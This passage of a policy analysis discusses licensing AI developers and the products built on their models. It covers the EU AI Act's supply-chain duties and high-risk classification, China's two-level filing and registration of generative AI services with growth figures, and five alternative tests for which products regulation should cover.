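The developer's file would contain trade secrets, and McKernon and colleagues propose keeping most of the information in their register confidential. A regulator could hold the file and let the chatbot firm cite it by its reference number. The firm would then be vouching for its product partly on evidence it had never read, so it seems fairer to make the developer legally responsible for that evidence.

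The developer may also test one version of a model and supply another. *Certified Safe* lists model substitution among the challenges that need significant further work, and cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An honest update can cause a similar problem, since tests of the March version may no longer be accurate for the version patients are using in June. The application would have to name the exact version, and the developer would have to tell its customers before changing it. Even then, one faulty test could undermine all 1,000 approvals, because they would rely on the same evidence.

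### Passing information down the chain

Deployers also need practical knowledge of a model's weaknesses. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act covers this for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, replaced two of its main provisions.

When a company supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system, the supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. When a new firm becomes the provider of a system already on the market, for example by modifying it, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

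If the symptom chatbot counted as a high-risk system, the firm would need a written agreement with the developer of its model. The developer might disclose that the model tends to underrate symptoms when patients write in a second language. The firm could then test for that problem with realistic conversations. The framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have required developers to disclose essential facts about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to companies deploying their models, whatever the level of risk.

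The European duties have gaps. The original provider of a system does not have to help a new provider if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The provision on written agreements has no such exception, so a developer that knowingly supplied the chatbot's model would still have to agree on terms. However, it could refuse to supply the firm at all.

The agreement could be weak because the law leaves the two companies to specify what information is necessary, with only the "generally acknowledged state of the art" as a guide. A small firm has little bargaining power against a developer with thousands of customers and will probably receive standard terms. A regulator could strengthen the small firm's position by publishing a minimum list of disclosures and refusing to approve products whose suppliers had not made them. It is still unknown how well the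 agreements work in practice. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the starting dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### When a developer loses its licence

An approved product stops working if its developer has to switch off the model, as Anthropic did for all its Mythos and Fable customers in June 2026. If this happened to the symptom chatbot, patients would get no answer at night, and a clinic that relied on it might have nobody to take their calls.

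Malgieri and Pasquale describe similar harm in Italy, where the data protection authority distressed many users by blocking the companion chatbot Replika and later ChatGPT in 2023. They think the authority was right to act but had to choose between two harms, and that requiring a licence before sale would have prevented that choice. This seems too optimistic, because a regulator can approve a product that later proves dangerous, and by then more people may depend on it.

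What happens to products when a developer's licence is suspended should depend on the reason for the suspension. If the developer filed an audit late, that does not make a medical chatbot more dangerous to patients, so officials could stop the developer from taking new customers and let existing products continue for a fixed period. If the model can break into computer networks and users can reach that ability through ordinary products, leaving the products running would defeat the purpose of the suspension. A chatbot that answers only questions about symptoms might expose less of the ability, but the firm would have to show that its filters work. If the developer falsified its medical tests, officials should suspend health products first.

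The proposals give officials strong powers but few rules for such cases. The board that ControlAI proposes could shut down models or applications. The regulator in *Certified Safe* could suspend or revoke a model's certification or fine the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, the developer would have a right to an expedited hearing, but the summary mentions no such right for businesses that depend on the model.

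Forty-five days without a model could ruin a small firm with one product. To reduce that risk, a regulator could require a continuity plan as a condition of approval. The chatbot's plan might include a staffed phone line, a message telling patients to call it, and a second model that the firm had already tested.

### Products that do not fit the pattern

Once the firm has a second model, it may start using both. The chatbot could send routine questions to a cheap model and worrying ones to a stronger model, or change supplier during an outage. Every model would need to be eligible, and under the EU's rules the firm would need an agreement with each supplier. It would be harder to manage the evidence on how the models work together. Suppose one model sorts the questions, another drafts the answers and a third checks them. If the firm has four models available for each job, there are 64 possible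 combinations, and a poor choice of model for sorting could spoil the later stages. A regulator could approve a short list of combinations that the firm had tested. The firm would lose some flexibility but could keep the service running if one supplier lost its licence.

A product built on openly released weights may have no licensed developer behind it, for example because the publisher is abroad or has closed down. If the model is large enough to need a licence, a strict eligibility rule would ban every product that uses it. Waiving the rule would let a developer escape licensing by publishing its weights. The European Union requires no written agreements from suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, except general-purpose models. The publisher of such a model is still unlikely to sign an agreement with a chatbot firm it has never heard of.

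It might be better to let a deployer or hosting company sponsor the model by supplying the missing evidence and taking on the developer's duties. Few small firms could afford tests costing $2 million, so this would favour large hosts. One advantage of an open model is that a firm with its own copy can be sure that patients use the version it tested. Suspension becomes harder, though, because nobody can switch off every copy and officials would have to act against each product separately.

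A developer that sells its own products does not depend on an outside supplier, so the eligibility and information rules add little. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office is generally the only supervisor when the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, although national authorities remain responsible for some areas with specialist supervision. A single supervisor can compare the evidence for the model and the product, but the developer may be tempted to present its model tests as proof that the product is safe. The developer should still have to test each product separately.

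A developer that sells products built on its own model would compete with customers that do the same. Its product team could learn about every known failure of the model, while a customer building a chatbot would know only what the developer chose or had to disclose. A regulator could require the developer to give customers the same safety information that it gives its own team.

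## China's two levels: filed models and registered applications

China has the closest working example of a two-layer system. A company must file with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if it offers the public a generative AI service (one that produces text, images, audio or video) using its own model or one it has modified. If the company's application directly calls a model that has already completed filing, the company only has to register with a local internet office. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filings and 955 registrations.

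The upper level is not quite a developer licence, because companies file services that they want to offer to the public. A developer that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally has nothing to file. Filing therefore does little about theft or private use, two of the dangers that led Anderljung and colleagues to suggest licensing development itself.

### The legal basis

Both levels rest on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023). Seven government departments issued the Measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), attributes the explicit exemption for research and internal use to public comments on an earlier draft.

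The main duty, in Article 17, requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm. The phrase comes from the *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (translated by Sabio), which the regulator and the police ministry issued in 2018. Those rules covered forums, chat rooms, short videos and live streams, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to take part in particular activities. The duty therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public, and it can apply to a product that is unlikely to injure anyone.

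Article 17 does not mention registration. The Measures define a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a generative AI service, including through an API, so a developer and a firm that builds on its model seem to have the same duties. Article 16 requires government departments to develop rules for different classes and grades of service. Registration, the lighter level, appears in periodic notices from the Cyberspace Administration of China, such as *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), under which local offices handle applications that directly call a filed model. Officials could create this level without a new law, but applicants have no statutory text that defines it.

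Slightly earlier rules on synthetic media, from January 2023, already required both the supplier and the firm that uses its technology to file their algorithms if the service met the same trigger, according to Han Kun's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

### Registering an application

Local offices control the details. Shanghai's office, for example, announced its own arrangements for accepting filings in April 2024 (Mok 2024, *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing*). Registration has no uniform national checklist, according to *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio 2026). Sabio writes for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with the procedure and so has some interest in making it look demanding. However, an official guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*,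 confirms much of Sabio's outline.

To offer the symptom chatbot to patients in Guangzhou, the firm behind it would first have to prove that the underlying model has completed filing. A brand name is not enough, because a developer may have several models under separate filings, and a model's official name may differ from its commercial one. Sabio advises getting written confirmation from the developer, along with a contract that requires the developer to answer officials' questions and to warn the firm if the model or its filing changes.

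The firm then asks the provincial internet office for a form and describes the product. Under the Guangzhou guide, the description covers the product's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and how the firm moderates content. The firm must also provide the privacy policy and the agreement for using the model. Offices may also want a description of data flows. For the chatbot, this would trace a patient's message from the clinic's website to the firm's server, on to the developer's model and back through any filters.

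The firm tests the chatbot before applying, and must submit the test questions and a list of keywords that the product blocks. Applicants for a full filing must also submit a safety assessment report, but the Guangzhou bureau exempts registration applicants. The difference may be smaller elsewhere, since Sabio includes test results in a typical registration package.

Officials also need to use the product. Guangzhou requires two kinds of test account, one with the applicant's additional moderation switched on and one with it switched off. An official can put the same question to both and see how much the chatbot's acceptable answers depend on that moderation.

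The provincial office then checks the documents and runs technical tests. If the product fails, the firm revises the documents or the model based on the office's comments and applies again. A full filing then goes to the national regulator, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time. The Guangzhou guide describes a single procedure for both levels, but the national notices assign registration to the local offices.

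A successful applicant receives a launch number. Once the chatbot is on the market, the firm must display the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A patient or journalist can then find out which model the chatbot uses. Product makers elsewhere often don't disclose this.

There is no national time limit for this, and Sabio suggests allowing several weeks to several months. Registration can therefore work much like approval, but the examination is narrower than it would be for a medical product. Guangzhou's list does not require evidence that a chatbot recognises a heart attack, and a health product may need separate permission from health-sector authorities.

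### When a product has to file instead

A product does not qualify for the lighter level if the firm changes the model or runs it independently. According to Sabio, a firm will probably need a full filing if it fine-tunes a model, merges it with another, downloads open weights and runs them for the public, or uses a foreign model that has not completed filing in China. It does not normally need one if it only writes instructions for an unchanged model or designs a new interface for it.

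Some products are harder to classify. The chatbot firm might connect a filed model to a library of medical guidelines, so that the software finds relevant passages and sends them to the model with each question. The model is unchanged, but its answers may be very different. Sabio thinks such a product may still qualify for registration, depending on how the library and safety controls affect the output, and recommends asking the local office first.

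The treatment of fine-tuning fits evidence from Williams and colleagues that even harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards. The rule on open weights is more debatable. A hospital might want to run a model on its own computers to keep patients' messages private, but if it offers the service to the public, it probably faces the heavier procedure, including questions about training data it did not choose and may never have seen. Renting access from a company that has already filed is easier, even if it is worse for privacy.

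The level depends on who controls the model and hardly at all on how much the product could harm people. A poetry generator with a fine-tuned model would need a full filing, while a symptom chatbot that calls an unchanged model would only need to register. Sabio's examples of products registered in May and June 2026 include a dictionary, an insurance assistant, a singing and songwriting model from Tencent Music, and applications from two hospitals. Registration itself does not sort products by danger, though separate medical rules may make up for this.

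### Companion services

China uses a more direct test of risk for products that imitate a human companion. Five departments jointly issued measures on these services in spring 2026, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) notes, and the measures took effect in July. They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft, which appears in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), did not include "sustained" in its definition. 解 and colleagues list virtual partners and AI counselling as typical cases, and put ordinary customer service, question answering and work assistants outside the measures. The symptom chatbot would probably be outside them too, unless the firm redesigned it to keep lonely patients company.

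A provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet office when it launches the service or adds human-like functions. It must do so again if new technology substantially changes the service, or if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials can also require an assessment for other reasons, such as risks to national security or the public interest. The provider of a small companion app must therefore assess it at launch and again if it becomes popular, when its faults would affect many more people.

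The 2018 rules already made growth a ground for reassessment, but in vaguer terms. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* describes that condition as a marked increase in users that significantly changes the service's influence on public opinion or its ability to mobilise people. A company can check a fixed number for itself, but a service with 90,000 very dependent monthly users may do more harm than one with 150,000 casual users.

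The duties in the 2026 measures also address identifiable harms to users. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They must remind users that they are talking to an AI, check ages, and never offer minors a virtual intimate relationship. If a user clearly says that they are attempting suicide or self-harm, the provider must offer help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companion services can also need a filing, and one of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 was a companion service.

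### How the two levels have grown

The regulator publishes running totals of both filings and registrations. The table's starting point comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The 2025 figures come from two reports by the news service MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures for the first four months of 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its sequel. The summer figures come from two reports by the financial news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). English-language reports often translate both procedures as "registration";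 the 439 services in MLex's headline, for example, are filings.

| Date | Total filed | Total registered | Filed since previous row | Registered since previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | – | – | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | 137 | 128 | MLex |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 309 | 202 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 48 | 46 | Digital Policy Alert |
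| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 72 | 49 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 120 | 68 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 124 | 133 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 133 | 224 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Between June 2025 and October 2026, filings nearly tripled and registrations quadrupled. Most of the recent difference in growth has come since the summer of 2026. In the first half of that year, companies completed 240 filings and 163 registrations, but in the next four months they completed 257 and 357.

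The notices do not explain the change, but its timing fits pressure from officials best. A national campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets included missing filings and registrations, had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products by July, according to Merits & Tree's July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026). Some makers of those products, or competitors who saw what happened to them, may have decided to register. Another plausible reason is that application makers now have many filed models to choose from and can avoid the heavier procedure by calling one, but that would produce steady growth, not a near doubling of registrations from one two-month period to the next.

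Local subsidies may have helped in places. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* sets out a subsidy for organisations of up to half the cost of using a model, capped at 5 million yuan, provided the model has completed national filing. This gives local firms a reason to choose a model that makes registration possible, but the subsidy does not depend on registering the application, and one zone could not account for a national increase.

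Part of the jump may also come from when local offices process their queues. Beijing announced 106 registrations in a single batch on 19 November 2026, according to a headline accompanying Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). That is almost half as many as the whole country had completed in September and October, so one office's timing can significantly change a two-month total. But registrations also grew outside Beijing. Guangdong province had 47 on 20 April, according to Yicai, and 108 six months later, according to National Business Daily's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

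### Volume and safety

The totals are good evidence that local offices can process hundreds of products, and they suggest that the system can keep running even when the work is spread unevenly. Shanghai alone had completed 211 registrations by early August (TechNode, *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211*, 2026), and Beijing had 147 in January (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026).

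Hundreds may still be a small share of the market. *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (EFE, in ABC Color, 2026) reports that China has more than 700 million users of generative AI. The campaign's 14,000 products also far outnumber the roughly 2,200 entries at both levels, although many of those products may have broken other rules. Nobody can calculate how complete the register is without a count of all the products that should be on it. The same offices also might not cope with a rule that covered every business tool.

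The figures are even less useful for judging safety, because the regulator counts only completed filings and registrations. An office could publish the same total whether it rejected half its applicants or none. The regulator's notices also do not state how many applications officials rejected or firms abandoned, the average wait, or how many serious incidents occurred after launch. The Guangzhou guide provides for failed applications but does not count them.

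To find out whether registration makes products safer, researchers would need to compare similar products with and without it. They might describe the same dangerous symptoms to medical chatbots before and after review, or compare complaints per million conversations. Neither the national notices nor the local announcements include such comparisons. The review could be improving products a great deal, since firms have to build and test filters before they apply, but it could also be rewarding firms that prepare well for the officials' questions.

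### Content control and other aims

The Chinese state's idea of safety includes political control, which is a central purpose of the system but not its only one. The first rule in Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The article also prohibits discrimination and protects privacy, intellectual property and users' physical and mental health.

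The technical standards are similarly mixed. A 2024 standard lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar internationally, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Others concern the right way to answer questions about China's history and political system. In its introduction to a later draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET judged that the text dealt mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying and defamation as well as criticism of the Party. The final version has more detail on personal data and copyright in training material. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are,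 given the intense competition among Chinese developers.

This emphasis probably reduces the work needed at the second level. An official can often recognise forbidden content by reading the answer, and a list of blocked words catches some of it automatically. Medical advice is harder to judge because the same words, such as "Rest and drink plenty of water", can be sensible for one patient and could kill another. A health regulator would need clinicians, realistic cases and a way to learn what happened to patients afterwards, so China's volume of registrations is a poor guide to how many medical products such a regulator could review.

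Several parts of the procedure would still work under a government with different aims. Officials could check a model's filing number, and the public display would help them trace a faulty model to the products that use it. Paired test accounts would be as useful for testing medical filters as political ones. The government would have to replace the trigger, probably with a list of risky uses, and write new test questions for each use.

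A country adopting a similar procedure would also need limits on official discretion that China's lacks. An office that can delay a chatbot indefinitely over its medical answers can also delay it over its political ones, whatever the law's stated purpose. Published criteria, a deadline, a right of appeal and a rule against refusing products for expressing lawful opinions would make this harder. These protections take time and cost money, so a country that adopted them should expect its second level to run more slowly than China's.

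## Which AI products would be covered

China's two levels sort products mainly by who controls the model and hardly at all by danger. A country that wanted a different result would need a different test for deciding which products to cover. Existing laws and proposals contain five:

- Under a licensed-model test, the state covers every product that runs on a model whose developer needs a licence. ControlAI's application licence works this way.
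- Under a purpose test, it covers products whose declared purpose is on a list of risky uses, as in the EU's AI Act.
- Under a public-offer test, it covers products offered to the public and leaves out tools that organisations keep for their own staff. China's Interim Measures draw this line.
- Under a user-threshold test, it covers a product once enough people use it. China's rules on companion services include such a threshold.
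- Under a modification test, it covers products whose deployer has changed the model's abilities or safeguards. Williams and colleagues sketched duties of this kind.

The purpose test takes the most work to write, because lawmakers have to decide in advance which uses are dangerous and describe them precisely enough for a company to tell whether its product is covered. The EU has the most detailed version.

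### Regulated products and their safety components

A system can enter the AI Act's high-risk class through existing product-safety law or through a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, cover both routes. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably rely on them. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission had scheduled the final version for the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so some of the examples below may change.

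Under the product-safety route, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The symptom chatbot would probably enter the high-risk class this way, because EU law treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device and usually requires an outside body to assess it.

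An AI system is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission uses gas appliances as an example. A program that adjusts combustion to save fuel has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A program that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

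Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They thought the old wording could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation, user assistance, performance or quality control do not count as safety components. This exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

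The fuel-saving program therefore stays in the class if a fault could cause a fire. The change gives makers of televisions and washing machines more certainty, but it probably removes few dangerous products from the class. The May draft switches between failures that "could" and "would" endanger people, while the July law uses "would", so the final guidelines will need to explain how likely the danger must be.

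Two other changes affect the product route more directly. A product no longer qualifies if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The EU also moved its machinery law to a different part of Annex I (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), so it will regulate AI in machines mainly through machinery law.

Despite the condition about outside assessment, some high-risk products may reach the market without any outside body having examined them. Some safety laws let a manufacturer that follows official technical standards assess its own product, and the product still stays in the high-risk class.

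### Uses in eight areas

The second route is for stand-alone systems. Annex III of the Act names eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses listed there, and the list is exhaustive. It includes scoring a person's creditworthiness, for example, but not a company's. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, not for the police, so its system is outside the law-enforcement area.

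The entry on recruitment covers systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission classifies as high-risk both a tool that ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description and one that searches social media for candidates and draws up a shortlist. The list does not cover a tool that helps an applicant rewrite a CV for a vacancy, because the applicant controls it, even though it may affect who gets an interview.

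A product stays on the list even if a human reviews its output. An employer cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter click "approve" on each ranking, because the system's purpose is still to evaluate candidates. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

The draft chapter on Annex III takes nearly 150 pages to describe uses this closely, and it still leaves borderline cases. An AI system that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, since those choices can affect who gets the job.

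### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can leave the high-risk class if its own part in the work is minor. Article 6(3) sets four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough:

| Condition | Example from the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work |
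| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking anonymised hiring records for signs of bias |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. A tool that scores applicants would normally do this. Even a system that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

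The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. A national authority can later disagree, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

The four conditions describe what a system does and leave out how much harm a mistake could cause. The Commission wants providers to read them narrowly, but it does not ask for a separate assessment of the remaining risk. One of its own examples shows the weakness of this. It exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. If the tool fails to recognise a foreign degree, an applicant may never appear in the search results, which is no better for her than a low ranking. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks,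 a slip that the final version should fix.)

### Intended purpose, general-purpose systems and agents

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even if the provider could have foreseen it. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how their systems are classified. General-purpose systems are especially difficult to classify because they can perform many of the listed tasks without the provider mentioning them.

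The European Commission proposes to treat high-risk uses as part of an AI system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements show a recruiter using the system to rank applicants.

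Read literally, this could make many general chatbots high-risk. Their makers will probably exclude the listed uses in every document they publish, which would shift the burden to customers. An employer that used such a chatbot to rank CVs would be changing its intended purpose, and Article 25 of the Act could then make the employer its provider. In that case, a small business would have to meet obligations designed for software makers, using a model it knows little about and with no right to assistance from the chatbot's original provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may soften this result.

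The draft also covers agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. If several components or agents work together toward a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system. A firm therefore could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting its CV screener into one tool that extracts skills, another that compares them with the job and a third that sorts the results. A component stays outside the class only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

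This works for an agent with a fixed job but is less useful when the user chooses the goal each time, such as booking a flight on Monday and shortlisting candidates on Tuesday. The rule on general-purpose systems would presumably apply then, so the agent's classification would depend on how its maker advertised it.

### Six products under the five tests

The tests give very different answers when officials apply them to the same products. For this comparison, only large frontier models need a licence, the user threshold is 100,000 people a month, and the purpose test is the EU's high-risk classification. The six products are:

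- a developer's general chatbot with many millions of users, some of whom use it for therapy
- a CV-screening tool that a few recruiters at one company use, built on an unchanged frontier model
- a coding agent that anyone can buy, with 40,000 users, which runs on a frontier model and can change its customers' live computer systems
- a button that summarises documents in an office program with millions of users, also using a frontier model
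- a small open-weight model that a firm has fine-tuned to write product descriptions and offers online to 5,000 users
- an agent that someone has built on a frontier model to read their own email and pay their bills

| Product | Licensed model | Listed purpose | Offered to the public | 100,000 users | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot used for therapy | Yes | Not because of therapy | Yes | Yes | No |
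| Internal CV-screening tool | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Usually not | Yes | No | Only if added tools count |
| Summary button | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personal agent | Yes | No | No | No | Only if added tools count |

None of the tests separates the chatbot that people use for therapy from the summary button on the basis of how dangerous each use is. Both products use a licensed model without changing it and have a huge number of users, and neither therapy nor summarising is on the EU's list. The chatbot might still be high-risk if its maker failed to exclude hiring or exam marking, but the checks would then concern those uses rather than therapy. A company that sold a chatbot specifically to treat depression would probably have to follow medical device law. The maker of a general chatbot can avoid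 this by making no medical claims, even if many people use it for therapy.

The EU list also covers emotion recognition, but only from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. The Commission counts voice and the way someone types as biometric, but not the content of typed text. A chatbot that infers sadness from a user's typed words would therefore fall outside this entry, but one designed to infer it from her tone of voice could be high-risk.

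The CV-screening tool gives the opposite result. Its few users are all employees, so the public-offer and user-threshold tests do not cover it, but the people it can harm are the applicants, who never use it. A threshold could instead count everyone a product affects, as Malgieri and Pasquale's figure of a million people does. That would cover a very large recruiter's software but not a tool used by one employer.

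The coding agent could delete a customer's records or shut down a payment system. The EU list would cover it if its provider intended it as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network, but ordinary business systems are not on the list. The modification test would cover it if giving an unchanged model new tools counts as changing its abilities. Williams and colleagues' definition includes software built around a model, so it would cover both this agent and the personal one. A law limited to fine-tuning would cover neither, even though their risk comes from access to live systems or a bank account.

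Whether the fine-tuned model is covered depends on which version of the modification test a country adopts. The version that Williams and colleagues sketched applies only to changes to models that the law already regulates, so it would exclude this small model. They want any rules for modifiers to use selection criteria, because modifiers range from individuals to large corporations. Ideally the criteria would pick out only modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. They note that a modification may be more dangerous if the original model is highly capable or its weights are public, which suggests looking first at the original model.

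The amount of computing power used for a modification would be a simpler criterion but a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes little computing power. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, which could bring the modifier under the rules for model developers. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected these rules to apply to very few firms that modify models.

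Any licensed-model test needs exemptions because, read literally, it would require people to apply for permission to use a personal agent to automate their own bills. The AI Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Such an exemption is easy to justify when only the owner uses the agent, but people also share their agents. If the owner published this one and 50,000 people installed it, a fault could empty many bank accounts. The law would therefore need to define when a personal agent becomes a product.

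### How often real systems count as high-risk

How broad the purpose test is in practice depends on how many products have a listed use. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it assumed in its impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Later studies of actual systems found larger shares.

In March 2023 the German initiative appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which classified more than 100 systems that companies use in their business functions. It based the classification on the drafts that the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament were then negotiating. It classified 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

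Classification is difficult partly because it can require both technical and legal expertise. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) reports that the computer scientists on the team recognised some high-risk cases that the lawyers had not, while other cases needed a lawyer to identify them. A small company without both kinds of expertise could easily misclassify its own product in good faith.

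The appliedAI Institute for Europe carried out a larger study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, after the Act became law. It classified 628 German AI startups by the riskiest use of their AI, combining legal experts' work with a language model's classifications and manual checks. It reached no conclusion for 69. Of the other 559, it classified 142 (25.4%) as high-risk and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk. The remaining 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The study found no banned uses.

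The share of unclear cases fell from 40% to 11% between the two appliedAI studies. The final law may be easier to apply than the drafts, but the studies also used different methods and samples, so the drop is not good evidence that the Act became clearer. Neither sample represents the whole market. Startups may choose fields such as health and recruitment more often than other software makers. Counting only each startup's riskiest use also raises the high-risk share, since the same company may sell several harmless products.

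The exemption for minor tasks should lower the share. The 2023 analysis of the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, a public collection of classified systems, did not take the exemption into account, according to a warning on the database. The database began with 106 systems that appliedAI had classified before March 2023, and a 2024 guide from the institute gives its later size as 641. Nobody appears to have measured how many high-risk systems would qualify for the exemption as the Commission now reads it.

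### A market of 10,000 products

The studies allow a rough estimate of how many products a purpose test would cover in a market of 10,000. No comparable studies exist for the other tests, so the estimates below for those tests use invented shares.

| Test | Share of products | Products covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed purpose | 5–15% | 500–1,500 | The Commission's 2021 assumption |
| Listed purpose | 18–58% | 1,800–5,800 | 2023 study; the upper figure counts every unclear case as high-risk |
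| Listed purpose | 23–34% | 2,300–3,400 | Startup study, including the 69 unclear cases in the total |
| Licensed model | 60% | 6,000 | Invented |
| Offered to the public | 50% | 5,000 | Invented |
| 100,000 monthly users | 1% | 100 | Invented |
| Modified model, fine-tuning only | 10% | 1,000 | Invented |
| Modified model, including instructions and tools | 95% | 9,500 | Invented |

Estimates for listed purposes range from 500 to 5,800, so a regulator that hired staff for the lowest estimate could face more than ten times the expected work. The definition of "modified" matters almost as much, because a law that counted instructions as modifications would cover nearly the whole market.

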